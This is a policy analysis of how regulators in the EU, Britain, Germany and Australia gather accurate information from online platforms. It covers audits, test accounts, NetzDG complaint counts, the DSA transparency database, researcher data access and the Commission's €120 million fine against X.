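The company also chooses its auditor. The DSA bars firms that have sold related services to the platform in the previous 12 months, limits a firm to ten consecutive years of these audits, and forbids fees that depend on the result. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but a firm hoping for next year's contract still has a reason to avoid upsetting its client, as in financial auditing.

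Financial auditors have detailed accounting standards to apply, but a DSA auditor must decide whether a platform's measures against systemic risks are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". There is no agreed threshold for how many self-harm videos a recommender system can show a teenager before the measures count as ineffective. Two competent auditors could therefore disagree, and either might rely on the platform's own definitions. DSA audits are probably most reliable on narrow duties, such as whether a platform tells users why it removed a post, which an auditor can check by reading a sample of notices.

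### Experts, inspections and interviews

Britain's system of skilled persons deals with part of the conflict of interest. Ofcom can choose the expert and sets the question, although the company still pays. People who work for the company must give the expert reasonable help. Ofcom must obtain an expert's report before it can order a service to use particular technology to detect terrorist or child abuse material, which is a costly and intrusive remedy. Independent experts may be hard to find, because many people who understand these systems have worked for the companies that run them.

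Ofcom can enter business premises without a warrant if it gives seven days' notice, and a court can issue a warrant if giving notice would not work. Seven days is long enough to coach staff but probably too short to invent a convincing history of a software system. The larger problem is that the data may be on servers abroad, leaving little to inspect in the office. The Commission's power to order access to databases and algorithms may therefore be more useful than its power to seal a room, provided that its staff know which database tables to examine.

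Interviews are best for establishing what people knew. In the Facebook merger case, investigators could have separately questioned an engineer and someone who wrote the misleading answer, then compared their accounts. But interviews under the DSA are voluntary except during inspections, and people are less likely to agree to one the more they have to hide.

### Test accounts

Test accounts work even when a company refuses to cooperate. For example, New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta in December 2023 based partly on evidence from accounts that investigators had set up for fictional children.

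One account proves little about a recommender system, because its feed may reflect an accident of timing. A better test would use, say, 20 accounts with a stated age of 13 and 20 with a stated age of 25, all in the same city and watching the same first 50 videos for the same length of time. If the younger accounts then receive as many videos about extreme dieting as the older ones, the regulator has reason to question a company's claim that it filters such videos for children. The regulator would still not know how many real children see these videos.

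Companies may also recognise test accounts. Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. A platform could similarly detect accounts that connect from a regulator's network or behave too regularly, and treat them differently. Ordinary software for catching fake accounts may also restrict or delete test accounts, even if the company has no bad intent.

Test accounts are also poor at finding a wrong number. Investigators would have struggled to discover the OnlyFans setting this way, because age estimates vary from face to face. They would have needed many volunteers in their early twenties to tell a threshold of 20 from one of 23, and checking the settings would have been much easier.

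### Whistleblowers

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed thousands of internal documents, including research on how Instagram affected teenage girls' feelings about their bodies. No regulator could have requested that research by name, because outsiders did not know it existed. The Commission opened a channel for whistleblowers under the DSA in 2024.

A regulator cannot control when leaks happen, and an insider may have seen only one side of an argument or hold a grudge. A leaked document is often most useful for writing a more precise information notice. Once a regulator knows a study's title and date, it can demand the full study and the replies to it, and the company can no longer plausibly claim to have no such record.

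### What Australia's reviewer found missing

The statutory review led by Delia Rickard and published by the Department of Infrastructure covers investigations and information in a chapter and in recommendations 46 to 52. Rickard found that eSafety had only weak powers to test whether information was correct. The penalties also did not cover withheld information in the same way as withheld documents, so a company could exploit the gap by handing over a spreadsheet and refusing to explain it.

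Rickard also wanted services to keep certain records relevant to investigations, and wrote that eSafety needed enough staff and technology for its growing responsibilities. Later, during debate on the separate bill to enforce the minimum age for social media, the communications minister suggested that platforms were shredding documents. The Nightly's *Australia social media ban* reported that opposition senator Sarah Henderson saw no factual basis for this. She added that a minister worried about this should have put powers over documents into the age law before it took effect.

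The government released its response to the review on 14 April 2026, about 18 months after Rickard finished it (Australian Government, *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia*, 2026). Parliament passed the resulting legislation on 25 November (Smalley, *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*, 2026).

### New powers to question and test

The Australian Government published a draft, the *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), in September, and the bill changed before it became law. The Point's *What is the Digital Duty of Care, and will it work?* (2026) explains that the minister lost a proposed power to add to the lists of harmful material, and the bill gained exclusions for material such as journalism and academic research. The information powers remained in the bill after the consultation. The Senate Environment and Communications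 Legislation Committee's November report, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), lists investigative powers, data access and "sock puppet identities" among the main provisions. The September draft is the best guide to how the information powers work, although details and section numbers may differ in the final Act.

The draft replaces reports on the Expectations with "transparency reports" about the safety of a service. A notice can specify questions as well as subjects, which should end the argument X raised over "manner and form". eSafety can ask how well a safety measure works, what resources a company has to comply with the law, and how it performs against a benchmark eSafety names. A company still has to answer only as far as it is "capable of doing so", so the argument that the X settlement left unresolved will continue. Unlike British law, the draft does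 not expressly require the report to be accurate.

eSafety gains more from the rewritten sections 198 and 199. The draft extends the power to summon people to cover compliance with almost the whole Act, so eSafety could at last make an executive explain a doubtful transparency report under oath. It could also question a contractor or software supplier, which in a case like OnlyFans might be the quickest way to the truth.

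eSafety could also give follow-up questions legal force under the draft by putting them in a section 199 notice with a binding deadline and no 28-day minimum. The draft would shift the judgment about capability to eSafety, which would need reason to believe that a person can answer before sending the notice. The duty to comply does not repeat the exception for companies that cannot answer.

The draft closes the gap in penalties that Rickard identified. Refusing to give information, produce documents or answer questions can all lead to the same 12 months in prison or civil penalty of 1,000 penalty units, which is A$364,000 for an individual at the A$364 per unit given by the law firm Lander & Rogers. Witnesses must answer even if the truth might incriminate them, but prosecutors generally cannot use an individual's answers against that person unless the answers were false. The examination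 takes place in private, and the witness can bring an adviser.

The draft lets both eSafety and approved university researchers assume a false identity, even if a platform's terms forbid it. They can create accounts, record what they see, try out features and test how the service responds. They can engage with other users only as far as necessary to stop the service from closing the account. This limit will sometimes make the test less realistic, because a typical teenager would reply to other users.

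eSafety alone can use these identities to generate material with an AI service, and only if producing, sharing or possessing the material is not a crime. It could test whether a chatbot encourages an invented 14-year-old to stop eating. The new power would not let it test whether an image generator produces child abuse material, arguably the most important question about such a tool, so eSafety would need another legal exception or would have to rely on the company's own tests.

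The draft also allows for later rules requiring companies to give data to approved researchers, and leaves most of the details to those rules. A separate provision would let eSafety require a provider to name a contact person who lives in Australia. A notice given to that person would count as given to the provider, which would have made Telegram's argument about delivery much harder to make.

Lawsuits by users could also test companies' answers. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) reported that the government won the Greens' support in the Senate by letting people sue platforms for harm. Courts can order the parties in a lawsuit to disclose documents, so a user's case might show that an answer eSafety had accepted was wrong.

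### Powers that the draft leaves out

The draft has no equivalent of the DSA's annual audits or Britain's skilled persons. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026) discusses requiring audits case by case, so the government had at least considered them. The draft also gives eSafety no new power to enter premises or watch a platform's systems as they operate. eSafety could inspect and copy documents under section 199, but it would first have to know roughly which ones to request.

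The draft requires companies to assess their risks at least once a year and before any change that could create new ones, keep each assessment for six years, and hand it over within 30 days of a request. They must also record how effective they expect each safety measure to be and why, which lets eSafety compare the predictions with what happened. But the draft does not require companies to keep the logs behind the assessment, so they could delete evidence that a prediction was wrong.

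The Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, seems to want more than this. Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms* reports that in a November statement marking her ten years in the job, she called for regulators to have the technical skills and powers to examine platforms and AI systems independently. She argued that companies' policies and assurances cannot establish whether their safeguards work, and the cases of false answers support this view. The skills may be as hard to get as the powers, because eSafety would be hiring from the same small pool of engineers as the companies it regulates, presumably for less money.

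### The start date and existing notices

Under the September draft, the duty of care and the new information powers take effect a year after the bill receives Royal Assent and becomes law. On the day they take effect, the draft also repeals the part of the Act that contains the Expectations and the notices based on them. Until then, eSafety can keep issuing notices under sections 49 and 56. The law firm Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* (2026) also describes the new regime as a replacement for the Expectations and the industry codes.

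The effect of the repeal on a notice still running that day is less clear, because the draft's transitional provisions preserve certain authorisations, agreements and guidelines but do not mention notices. Australia's general law on interpreting statutes protects liabilities that arose before a repeal, so a company that had already missed a deadline could probably still face a penalty. A company whose report was due a week after the repeal would have a better argument against one. The periodic notices of July 2024 will have finished by then, so the problem would mainly affect new notices, and eSafety can avoid it by setting their deadlines before the repeal.

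There could still be a gap in the reporting. A transparency report must cover at least six months, and the company then has at least 28 days to reply. If eSafety avoided asking about any time before the rules existed, as it did with Twitter, the first reports could not be due before about July 2028.

### Objections to covert accounts and wider powers

The proposal for false identities drew a fierce reaction. *Australia’s new ‘online safety’ bill seeks to create bot accounts* (2026), in the conservative American outlet Human Events, claimed that the bill would let the Commissioner use such accounts to spread information and manipulate public debate. The draft does not mention influencing debate, and its limit on engaging with other users weighs against this claim. But the wording is broader than testing requires. eSafety can assume a false identity to perform any of its functions, which include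 disseminating information about online safety, and the draft introduces its list of permitted activities with "without limitation". Restricting the power to research and checking compliance would answer the objection with little downside. eSafety could also publish how many identities it used each year.

Critics of the wider questioning powers worry that eSafety will use them without any sign of wrongdoing. The Institute of Public Affairs, a free-market think tank, warned of "regulatory fishing expeditions" against third parties in *Coercive new powers for eSafety to enforce u16 social media ban* (2026). The warning was about the separate minimum age bill, which the institute called a preview of the duty of care. The duty of care draft has a similarly low threshold, since eSafety could demand anything relevant to compliance without suspecting a breach.

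The chief executive of Australia's main consumer group for communications backed stronger powers for the minimum age law (Bennett (2026), in *Opening Statement*). There is a good reason not to require suspicion first, because a false answer often looks normal until someone checks it. Ofcom had no particular reason to suspect the number 23. Under the draft, a transparency notice must give reasons and the company can ask a tribunal to review it, but the draft adds neither protection for a section 199 notice, which can demand more and carries a prison sentence. Requiring reasons there too would take little effort. A right of review is harder to judge, since X's tribunal case held up one notice for more than two years.

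Johnson and Ambrose (2026), writing for an American technology policy institute, argued in *Comments to Australia's Senate Standing Committees on Environment and Communications* that unchecked enforcement power threatens encryption. The September draft exempts lawful private communications between consenting adults from the duty of care, but a service that cannot read its users' messages cannot tell which ones are lawful or whether a child is taking part. The threat comes mainly from eSafety's proposed power to order a company to take specified action. eSafety can use an information notice to ask an encrypted service how many abuse reports it receives and what it does about them without making it read anyone's messages.

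eSafety has also rejected the warning that the bill would chill free speech, replying that internet companies depend on engagement to make money (iTnews' *eSafety rejects warning of internet bill chilling free speech*). That is a reason to distrust the companies' own accounts of their services, but it does not answer people who distrust the regulator.

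## Getting accurate and comparable figures from regular reports

Regulators use regular reports to compare companies and to track them over time. The comparison can fail even if every company answers correctly, because companies can count different things under the same name. Germany had this problem in 2018, when social networks published their first reports under its Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG.

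### Why Facebook reported so few complaints

NetzDG's main duties covered networks with at least two million registered users in Germany. These networks had to handle complaints about posts that broke any of 22 criminal laws, including those against insult and incitement to hatred. A network that received more than 100 such complaints a year also had to publish a report every six months, stating how many complaints it had received and how many had led it to delete or block content.

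Germany's federal government later compared these reports in an evaluation of the law (Bundesregierung, 2020). For the first half of 2018, Twitter reported 264,818 complaints, YouTube 214,827 and Facebook 1,704. Facebook's figure was probably low because its complaint form was hard to find, since it is very unlikely that Twitter had 150 times as many illegal posts.

Facebook users could click a link near a post to report it for breaking Facebook's own rules, but to complain under NetzDG they had to find a separate form in the Help Center. According to Facebook's *NetzDG Transparency Report* (2018), the form asked for contact details, the sections of the Criminal Code the post had allegedly broken, the offending words or images, the reason they were unlawful, and an electronic signature. A user who saw a threat would naturally click the link beside it, and Facebook did not count that as a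 NetzDG complaint. Twitter and YouTube had put the NetzDG option in their ordinary reporting process, where many more people came across it.

Facebook's figure may have been an accurate count of the posts that people reported through the form, but it was useless as a measure of complaints about illegal posts. It was also misleading when compared with other networks' figures, because a network could appear to have fewer problems by making it harder to complain.

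In July 2019, the Federal Office of Justice, which enforced NetzDG, fined Facebook €2 million. Drabiniok (2019), in *Federal Office for Justice fines Facebook*, explains that the office noticed discrepancies between Facebook's NetzDG report and a separate report on how the company enforced its own rules. The office concluded that the NetzDG report listed only a fraction of the complaints about illegal content. It also criticised what Facebook had written about its complaints staff and about how it told people the outcome of complaints.

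DW's *Germany fines Facebook over hate speech complaints* (2019) reported Facebook's reply that the law was unclear. Facebook had a point, since the office accepted that NetzDG did not expressly forbid two separate channels. The office's definition was also awkward. In cases of doubt, it counted a complaint through either channel if the post was in fact illegal under NetzDG, so a company would have to judge the legality of every post users flagged before it could say how many complaints it had received. Requiring a separate total for each channel would have been simpler. According to Peukert's *Das Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetz* (2022), Facebook contested the fine, and the case was still open in October 2021.

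Other companies besides Facebook filed poor reports. The head of the office told the German parliament that the first reports were inadequate on almost every point the law required (Friehe (2020), in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme*), but that some companies reported much better after the office questioned them. Some companies had suggested a standard template, but the office wanted to see how companies reported before it wrote any guidance, so it spent the first two years comparing reports that did not match.

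### Counting posts or counting reports

One complaint can name several posts. Google counted each post separately, while Facebook's tables counted each submission of the form as one complaint. This difference can change the reported figures a lot, as an invented example shows.

Suppose two platforms each receive 100 reports, of which 90 name one post each and ten name 11 posts each, making 200 posts per platform. Each platform's moderators remove 30 of the posts named in the single-post reports and one post from each of the longer reports.

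| Invented example | Platform A counts posts | Platform B counts reports |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 200 | 100 |
| Led to a removal | 40 | 40 |
| Removal rate | 20% | 40% |

Platform B looks twice as strict, although both platforms have done the same thing. If both removed all 11 posts in each long report, Platform A's rate would rise to 70%, but Platform B's would stay at 40% because it had already counted those ten reports as successful.

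Facebook published enough detail to calculate removal rates by report and by post for the first half of 2018. It removed something in response to 218 of 886 reports, or 25%, and removed 362 of the 1,704 posts that people had named, or 21%. For the second half, IRIS, a newsletter on European media law, gave totals of 500 reports and 369 removed posts. It described the 1,048 posts named in those reports as "offences", which shows how easily the unit changes when someone summarises a platform's figures. The removal rate by post was 35%, and the German government's figures imply a rate by report of about 32%. Between the two halves of the year, Facebook's removal rate rose by 14 percentage points when counted by post and by about seven when counted by report.

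Facebook's breakdown by type of crime used yet another unit, counting each report once for every law the user cited. The 886 reports therefore appear 2,461 times in that table.

Even if every company counts posts, a removal rate depends on which posts people report. Before NetzDG, the youth protection organisation jugendschutz.net tested how the networks handled posts that broke German criminal law. YouTube removed 90% of the posts that the organisation reported as an ordinary user. In the first half of 2018, YouTube removed 27% of the posts in NetzDG complaints. Users also complain about many legal posts, so the lower rate does not show that YouTube had become more lenient. A company could raise its removal rate by discouraging weak complaints, without removing any more posts.

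### The EU's database of moderation decisions

The DSA, which has since replaced most of NetzDG, requires platforms to publish regular reports with moderation totals and to send a record of each moderation decision to a public database. This should make it possible to check the totals by adding up the records.

The records are statements of reasons, which Article 17 requires a platform to send to a user when it removes their post, limits its reach or suspends their account. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) lists the contents of a statement: the restriction, the facts behind it, any use of automation, the legal or contractual ground, and how to appeal. The platform must then send the statement, without personal data, to the Commission's Transparency Database, which opened in September 2023. An entry does not include the post itself, so a reader cannot tell whether the decision was right.

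*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) is the most detailed recent study of these data. It analyses all 630 million entries that the eight largest social media platforms in the EU submitted in the second half of 2025. The table gives examples of how the platforms filled in the main fields.

| Field | What it should record | How some platforms filled it in |
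|---|---|---|
| Ground | Whether the content was illegal or broke the platform's own terms | LinkedIn and Pinterest put content that did both under their terms; only Snapchat regularly used the field for marking both |
| Content type | Text, image, video and so on | Pinterest chose "other" for everything; X labelled almost all of its 218,000 entries "synthetic media" |
| Source | The platform's own initiative, a notice from a user, or a trusted flagger (an organisation with official recognition for its expertise in illegal content) | YouTube submitted one entry from a trusted flagger, but counted 84 such actions in its report |
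| Automation | Whether software found the content, and whether it made the decision | X marked nearly every entry as manual, although it usually acted on the day the post appeared |
| Dates | When the user posted, when the platform acted, and when it sent the entry | X took a median of 31 days to send its entries and TikTok 18, though the DSA forbids "undue delay" |

Many of these problems date from the start of the database. *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) examined 353 million entries that the same eight platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. Much of the data was inconsistent, and X's was the worst. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal and colleagues, 2024) studied 131 million entries from November 2023 and attributed the problems to the database's design, which left platforms a lot of discretion. These and other early studies, including *Content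 Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2023), found that platforms mostly cited their own terms without identifying the rule. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) found the same problems around a major election about a year after the launch.

Platforms understandably cite their terms, because to call a post illegal they must identify a law and explain how the post broke it, which may require a lawyer, whereas a moderator can apply a house rule in seconds. But if nearly every platform cites its terms, the database cannot show how much illegal content they remove, which is one of the first things a regulator would want to know. X told the Commission that it never acts on its own initiative because content is illegal, but it may still remove illegal posts under its terms. Some researchers now use language models to match the database's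 categories with platforms' rules, as in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026). This may help, but having platforms name the rule would be easier and more reliable.

The form caused some of the bad entries. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) points out that the form had no field for showing that a platform had acted against an account rather than a post. Platforms had to choose "other" and explain in free text. In the second half of 2025, more than three quarters of Meta's entries still had the content type "other", and all of these concerned accounts. A regulator that finds many entries under "other" should check for a missing category before it suspects evasion.

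### When the database and the reports disagree

Trujillo and colleagues also compared the entries with each platform's own report for the same six months. The two totals should be about the same for the largest group of decisions, those a platform takes on its own initiative under its own terms.

| Platform | Entries in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
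| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| YouTube (without advertisements) | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

The choice of source can greatly change a comparison. According to the database, TikTok took nearly 280 times as many actions per user as X. Based on the companies' own reports, the ratio is between four and five. A journalist with only the first figure could write that X had practically stopped moderating.

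For actions that followed users' notices about illegal content, some of the gaps are in the opposite direction. Snapchat sent the database about 1.76 million entries for such actions but counted 2,961 in its report. X reported 388,095, but none of its entries in the database list such a notice as the source.

Facebook's and Instagram's totals in their reports were close to those in the database, but their information on automation was inconsistent. Both platforms reported extensive automated moderation but marked no database entry as fully automated. Perhaps the people who fill in the two forms understand "automated" differently. They might differ, for example, on whether the word covers a decision that software makes under a policy a person wrote, or one of a thousand software decisions that a person approves at once.

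The comparison cannot show which source is right or detect actions that a platform left out of both. The sources may differ because the platform includes different kinds of action in each, or because separate teams prepare them, as Trujillo and colleagues suspect happens at X. Settling these questions would require examining the platform's internal logs, which a DSA auditor could do.

### The common templates and the first results

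Until recently, platforms also presented their regular reports in different formats and interpreted the categories differently. In *Commission harmonises transparency reporting rules under Digital Services Act*, the Commission gave these inconsistencies as its reason for introducing common templates. It adopted the templates in November 2024 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024). Platforms had to collect data for them from 1 July 2025, and the first reports were due by the end of February 2026. The largest platforms now all report on the same six-month periods, in machine-readable files, using the same categories as the database.

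In March 2026, the Commission announced in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* that people could now "easily compare" the volume of moderation decisions across platforms. Trujillo and colleagues found this too optimistic, because all eight platforms had problems with the instructions and some values were implausible. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Google suggested that it may have counted people more than once because privacy protections limit tracking across devices, but these figures were for signed-in users. X reported slightly more moderators proficient in English than moderators in total.

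The templates also call for figures on how well automated moderation works in each of the EU's 24 official languages. Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24, and X gave them for seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, which is a poor substitute in countries like Belgium, where people post in several languages. Pinterest gave no breakdown by language or country. Some platforms may not have the data. Snapchat said it does not generally track the language of content, and a photograph may have no language.

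Facebook's results show why a regulator should be careful about asking for "accuracy". The company reported an accuracy of 100% and a recall of 52%. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the software catches. Both figures can be right. Suppose that people publish a million posts, 1,000 of which break the rules, and the software removes 520 of those and 22 harmless posts. It has handled 99.95% of posts correctly, which rounds to 100%, but missed almost half of the rule-breaking ones. Software that never removed anything would still have an accuracy of 99.9%.

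YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' content and 99.96% for advertisements. If the first figure measures what the template was meant to measure, the software missed nearly everything it should have caught. It seems more likely that YouTube calculated the two figures differently, but readers cannot tell from the numbers.

The templates have still been useful. Researchers used to compare the reports with the database by hand, and they can now do much of this with a program, although they first had to correct some formatting errors. The 2026 reports may therefore look worse than earlier ones partly because their faults are easier to find. The Commission could catch many of these faults by checking each file automatically before publication, as Trujillo and colleagues recommend. A simple program could reject a country code in a language field, or a total smaller than one of its parts,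 but it could not detect that two companies understand "automated" differently.

### Drafting a reporting requirement

A drafter should begin by defining the unit. For complaints, this could be one post that one person reports through any channel, with a separate total for each channel. The definition also has to cover cases such as 50 people reporting the same post, or one person reporting it twice. The drafter can test it by sending companies a dozen invented cases and asking how they would count them. If their answers differ, the drafter can correct the wording before the companies report six months of incompatible data. Companies should also be able to apply the definition without getting a legal opinion on every post, because needing one was the weakness of the German office's approach.

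Platforms should report the two numbers behind every percentage. A platform that says it removed 40% of the posts people complained about should state how many it removed, the total, and whether that total includes complaints it rejected as incomplete. For automated moderation, recall (the share of rule-breaking posts that the software removed) and precision (the share of removed posts that broke the rules) are much more informative than accuracy. To estimate recall, a company has to check a sample of the posts its software left alone, so the regulator should ask how the company chose the sample and how large it was.

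Regulators can check a platform's totals if they have the raw data. If Facebook had supplied a list of complaints showing the channel, number of posts and outcome for each, the German office could have calculated every rate itself. The EU's database contains similar records, but so many that errors are hard to notice. A random sample of a few thousand records, with names removed, would often be enough to test a total, as long as the regulator chooses the sample and can ask to see the original cases.

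The company should explain its method in enough detail for someone else to repeat the count. It should say which systems the figures came from, what it excluded and whether it estimated anything. YouTube, for example, reported 6,024 moderators whose work does not depend on language, but did not explain what they do. The company should also say if it cannot follow the template. Snapchat explained why it reported by country, which was more useful than inventing a figure for each language. Trujillo and colleagues suggest allowing controlled additions to the templates for cases like this, so that companies do not have to put data into categories that do not fit.

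Finally, a company should tell the regulator before it changes how it counts, and report one period using both the old and new methods. For example, Pinterest's early data contained about half a database entry per user, but by the second half of 2025 there were about two. Part of the rise may come from comparing periods of different lengths. The rest could mean that Pinterest moderated more, or that it began recording each copy of an image separately. Figures for one period under both methods would help a reader work out how much of the rise came from a change in counting.

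## Opening platform data to outside researchers

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci needed no permission to compare platforms' reports with the EU's moderation database, because both are public, and they chose what to compare. With an information notice, officials choose the questions, and few other people may ever see the answers. When outsiders have access to the data, many can test the same claim, using different methods and knowledge that a regulator's staff may lack, such as fluency in Hungarian. But researchers cannot make a company explain an odd figure, and a careful study can take years.

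### Two routes under the Digital Services Act

The DSA gives researchers separate rights to the data that a platform displays and the data that it keeps to itself.

| | Public data: Article 40(12) | Internal data: Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| **What researchers can get** | Posts, reactions and other data visible on the service, in real time where technically possible | Data that outsiders cannot see, such as what a recommender system showed to different groups of users |
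| **Who qualifies** | Researchers who are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can protect the data | Researchers who meet the same conditions, belong to a research organisation and will publish their results free of charge |
| **Who decides** | The platform | The Digital Services Coordinator in the country of the platform's main EU establishment |
| **Time allowed** | "Without undue delay" | 80 working days for the coordinator, then 15 days for the platform to object |

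Article 40(12) lets a platform decide who may investigate it, which is an obvious conflict of interest. A public official decides under Article 40(4), but that process is much slower.

Nobody could use the route to internal data until the Commission had written detailed rules for it, known as a delegated act. It adopted them in July 2025, and they took effect on 29 October. An application goes through these steps:

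1. The researcher consults an overview of the platform's data, which the platform must publish so that outsiders know what they can request.
2. The researcher applies through an EU website, explaining the research question, why it requires these data, and how the team will protect them. The coordinator in the researcher's own country can make an initial assessment, but the one in the platform's country decides.
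3. If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a reasoned request. As Stieffatre reported in *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms*, the coordinator also determines the technical, legal and organisational arrangements for access.
4. If the platform asks for changes, the coordinator has 15 days to rule on them. If the two still disagree, the platform can ask for mediation.

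Even without mediation, a researcher could wait nearly five months for the data, so anyone studying an election campaign has to apply long before it starts. One regulator in Dublin has to handle most of the applications because most of the largest platforms have their EU headquarters in Ireland.

The record on public data is longer, and X's is the best documented. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), X received 151 applications in the two months after it opened a form for researchers on 9 November 2023, and approved none of them before 26 January 2024. By 8 May only 12 researchers had obtained access, while Twitter's earlier academic programme had served thousands. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, puts X's rejection rate at 95.8%.

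### The Commission's decision against X

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA, for a deceptive design and two failures to open data to outsiders. The US House Judiciary Committee made the decision public in January 2026. The Commission published it months later, according to MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published*.

The deceptive design was the blue checkmark, which Twitter used to give to prominent accounts after confirming who ran them. Under Elon Musk, X sold it to subscribers, including anonymous ones, and still called their accounts "verified". Fabbri notes that X's staff spent an average of only 53 to 79 seconds reviewing each application. Users had to get through three clicks, a pop-up window and a separate help page to learn what the mark meant. X also gave subscribers' replies more prominence, so an impostor could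 buy both the appearance of authenticity and a larger audience. X argued that people generally knew the mark's new meaning and that Twitter's old system had been flawed too. The second argument is weak, because the Commission's complaint was that X claimed to have verified people without reliably doing so.

### An advertising archive that was hard to search

Article 39 requires the largest platforms to keep a public, searchable archive of their advertisements until a year after each one last appeared. The archive must show the content, who paid and which groups the advertiser targeted. It should let people discover campaigns they did not already know about. In 2024, for example, the research group AI Forensics studied disinformation advertisements, probably of Russian origin, on Facebook and Instagram ahead of the European elections. The European Commission concluded that nobody could have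 detected a similar campaign through X's archive, because every search had to name an advertiser.

A search also had to specify a period and a single country, and it took three minutes and 20 seconds even if the result was an empty file. The Commission's technicians found that the web page sent X's system 100 queries, two seconds apart, to check whether the report was ready, and delivered it only after the hundredth. When they sent the 100 queries in quick succession, the report arrived within seconds. X confirmed that the delay came from the archive's design. At that speed, looking up one advertiser in all 27 EU countries would take an hour and a half.

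The archive was also incomplete. A researcher at the Institut des Systèmes Complexes in Paris took a random sample of 250 advertisements that X had shown to 151 users in France, and found only 58% of them in the archive. The main reason seemed to be that advertisements from suspended or deleted accounts had disappeared, and these are probably the ones that someone investigating scams or propaganda would most want to see. The Commission also checked the archive for a large advertiser in Germany. On 7 May 2024 it downloaded a list of more than 260 advertisements. Five weeks later, a search for the same period returned none, although some were less than a year old.

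For those that remained, the archive linked to the post instead of providing a copy, so the evidence was lost if the advertiser edited or deleted the post.

TikTok avoided a fine over its own advertising archive by making binding promises to improve it. The Commission had provisionally found the archive inadequate in May 2025, and it accepted the promises on the day of the X decision. TikTok agreed to show advertisements in full, including their links, and to add more ways to search. A company that cooperates can thus settle such a case in months, although only later tests can show whether the archive has become complete.

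### How X kept researchers out

From August to November 2023, X's main offer to researchers was its commercial data service. They could download 10,000 posts for US$100 a month, or a million for US$5,000 a month. People publish several hundred million posts on X every day, so the cheaper package was of little use for most research. X told the European Commission that researchers could have requested free access through a general email address, but it had not told researchers about this option. The Commission cited a survey in which researchers reported stopping or cancelling more than 100 projects between April and November 2023.

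The application form that followed created new obstacles. Three employees reviewed applications alongside their other work. Most rejection emails named a legal condition without explaining why the applicant did not meet it, and added that nobody monitored replies. After asking two applicants for extensive further information, X rejected them because they worked outside the EU, although Article 40(12) does not require researchers to work there. X also asked for details of organisations' board members and indirect funding, and two researchers told the Commission they feared it was mapping who paid for research in their field. They had some reason to worry, since X had sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in 2023 over its research.

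X gave successful applicants access for about six months and let them collect up to a million posts a month, a tenth of what Twitter had allowed academics for free. One applicant had asked for data until September 2026 but got it only until June 2024. X's terms also prohibited scraping, which means using software to copy what a website displays.

Much of the legal argument was about the word "solely". Researchers must use the data solely for research that contributes to understanding systemic risks in the EU. X thought the data had to serve that purpose directly and exclusively, and it asked one applicant three times to confirm that a project would cover misinformation about an election and not misinformation in general. The Commission replied that "solely" limits what researchers do with the data, not the scope of the project. The Commission's reading fits better with the word "contributes",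 because a study of misinformation in general can contribute to understanding how it affects European elections. Under X's reading, researchers would also have an incentive to ask narrower questions than they wanted to.

### The fine, the deadlines and X's response

The European Commission divided the fine into €45 million for the checkmark, €35 million for the advertising archive and €40 million for the barriers to researchers. It considered the checkmark breach the most serious because it harmed users directly. The Commission found that X had acted intentionally or at least negligently, but treated the newness of the law as a mitigating factor. It held X's Irish company, two parent companies and Musk personally liable for the whole sum, so that X could not avoid the fine by moving money within the group.

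X had 60 working days to explain how it would correct the checkmark and 90 to correct it. It had already changed the feature between May and September 2025, but the Commission thought the changes did not appear to end the breach. X also had 90 working days to submit an action plan for the archive and researcher access. Missing these deadlines could bring further penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay.

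On 16 February 2026, X and its owners challenged the decision in the EU's General Court. heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations* lists one case by the Irish company and X Holdings, another by X.AI Holdings, and a third by Musk. EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) shows that X.AI Holdings wants the court to annul the whole decision or, failing that, either the part addressed to X.AI Holdings or the fines imposed on it. The court could therefore uphold the findings about X but release a parent company from paying. Under the decision, the companies must pay provisionally or provide a financial guarantee while the cases continue.

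When the Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA, it did not order X to remove any posts, and €75 million of the fine was for withholding information from the public and researchers. ADF International, a campaign group supporting X, called the DSA an "online censorship law" in *X challenges €120m fine under EU censorship law at top European court* (2026), but that description does not fit this decision well.

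X nevertheless produced an action plan, which the Commission accepted in July 2026. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) lists commitments including a faster archive with better search, quicker decisions on applications, and free access for eligible researchers. X will also change its terms so that they no longer prohibit those researchers from scraping public data. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national coordinators, had judged the plan insufficient, particularly its audit arrangements. The Commission accepted it after clarifying several points that X must take into account.

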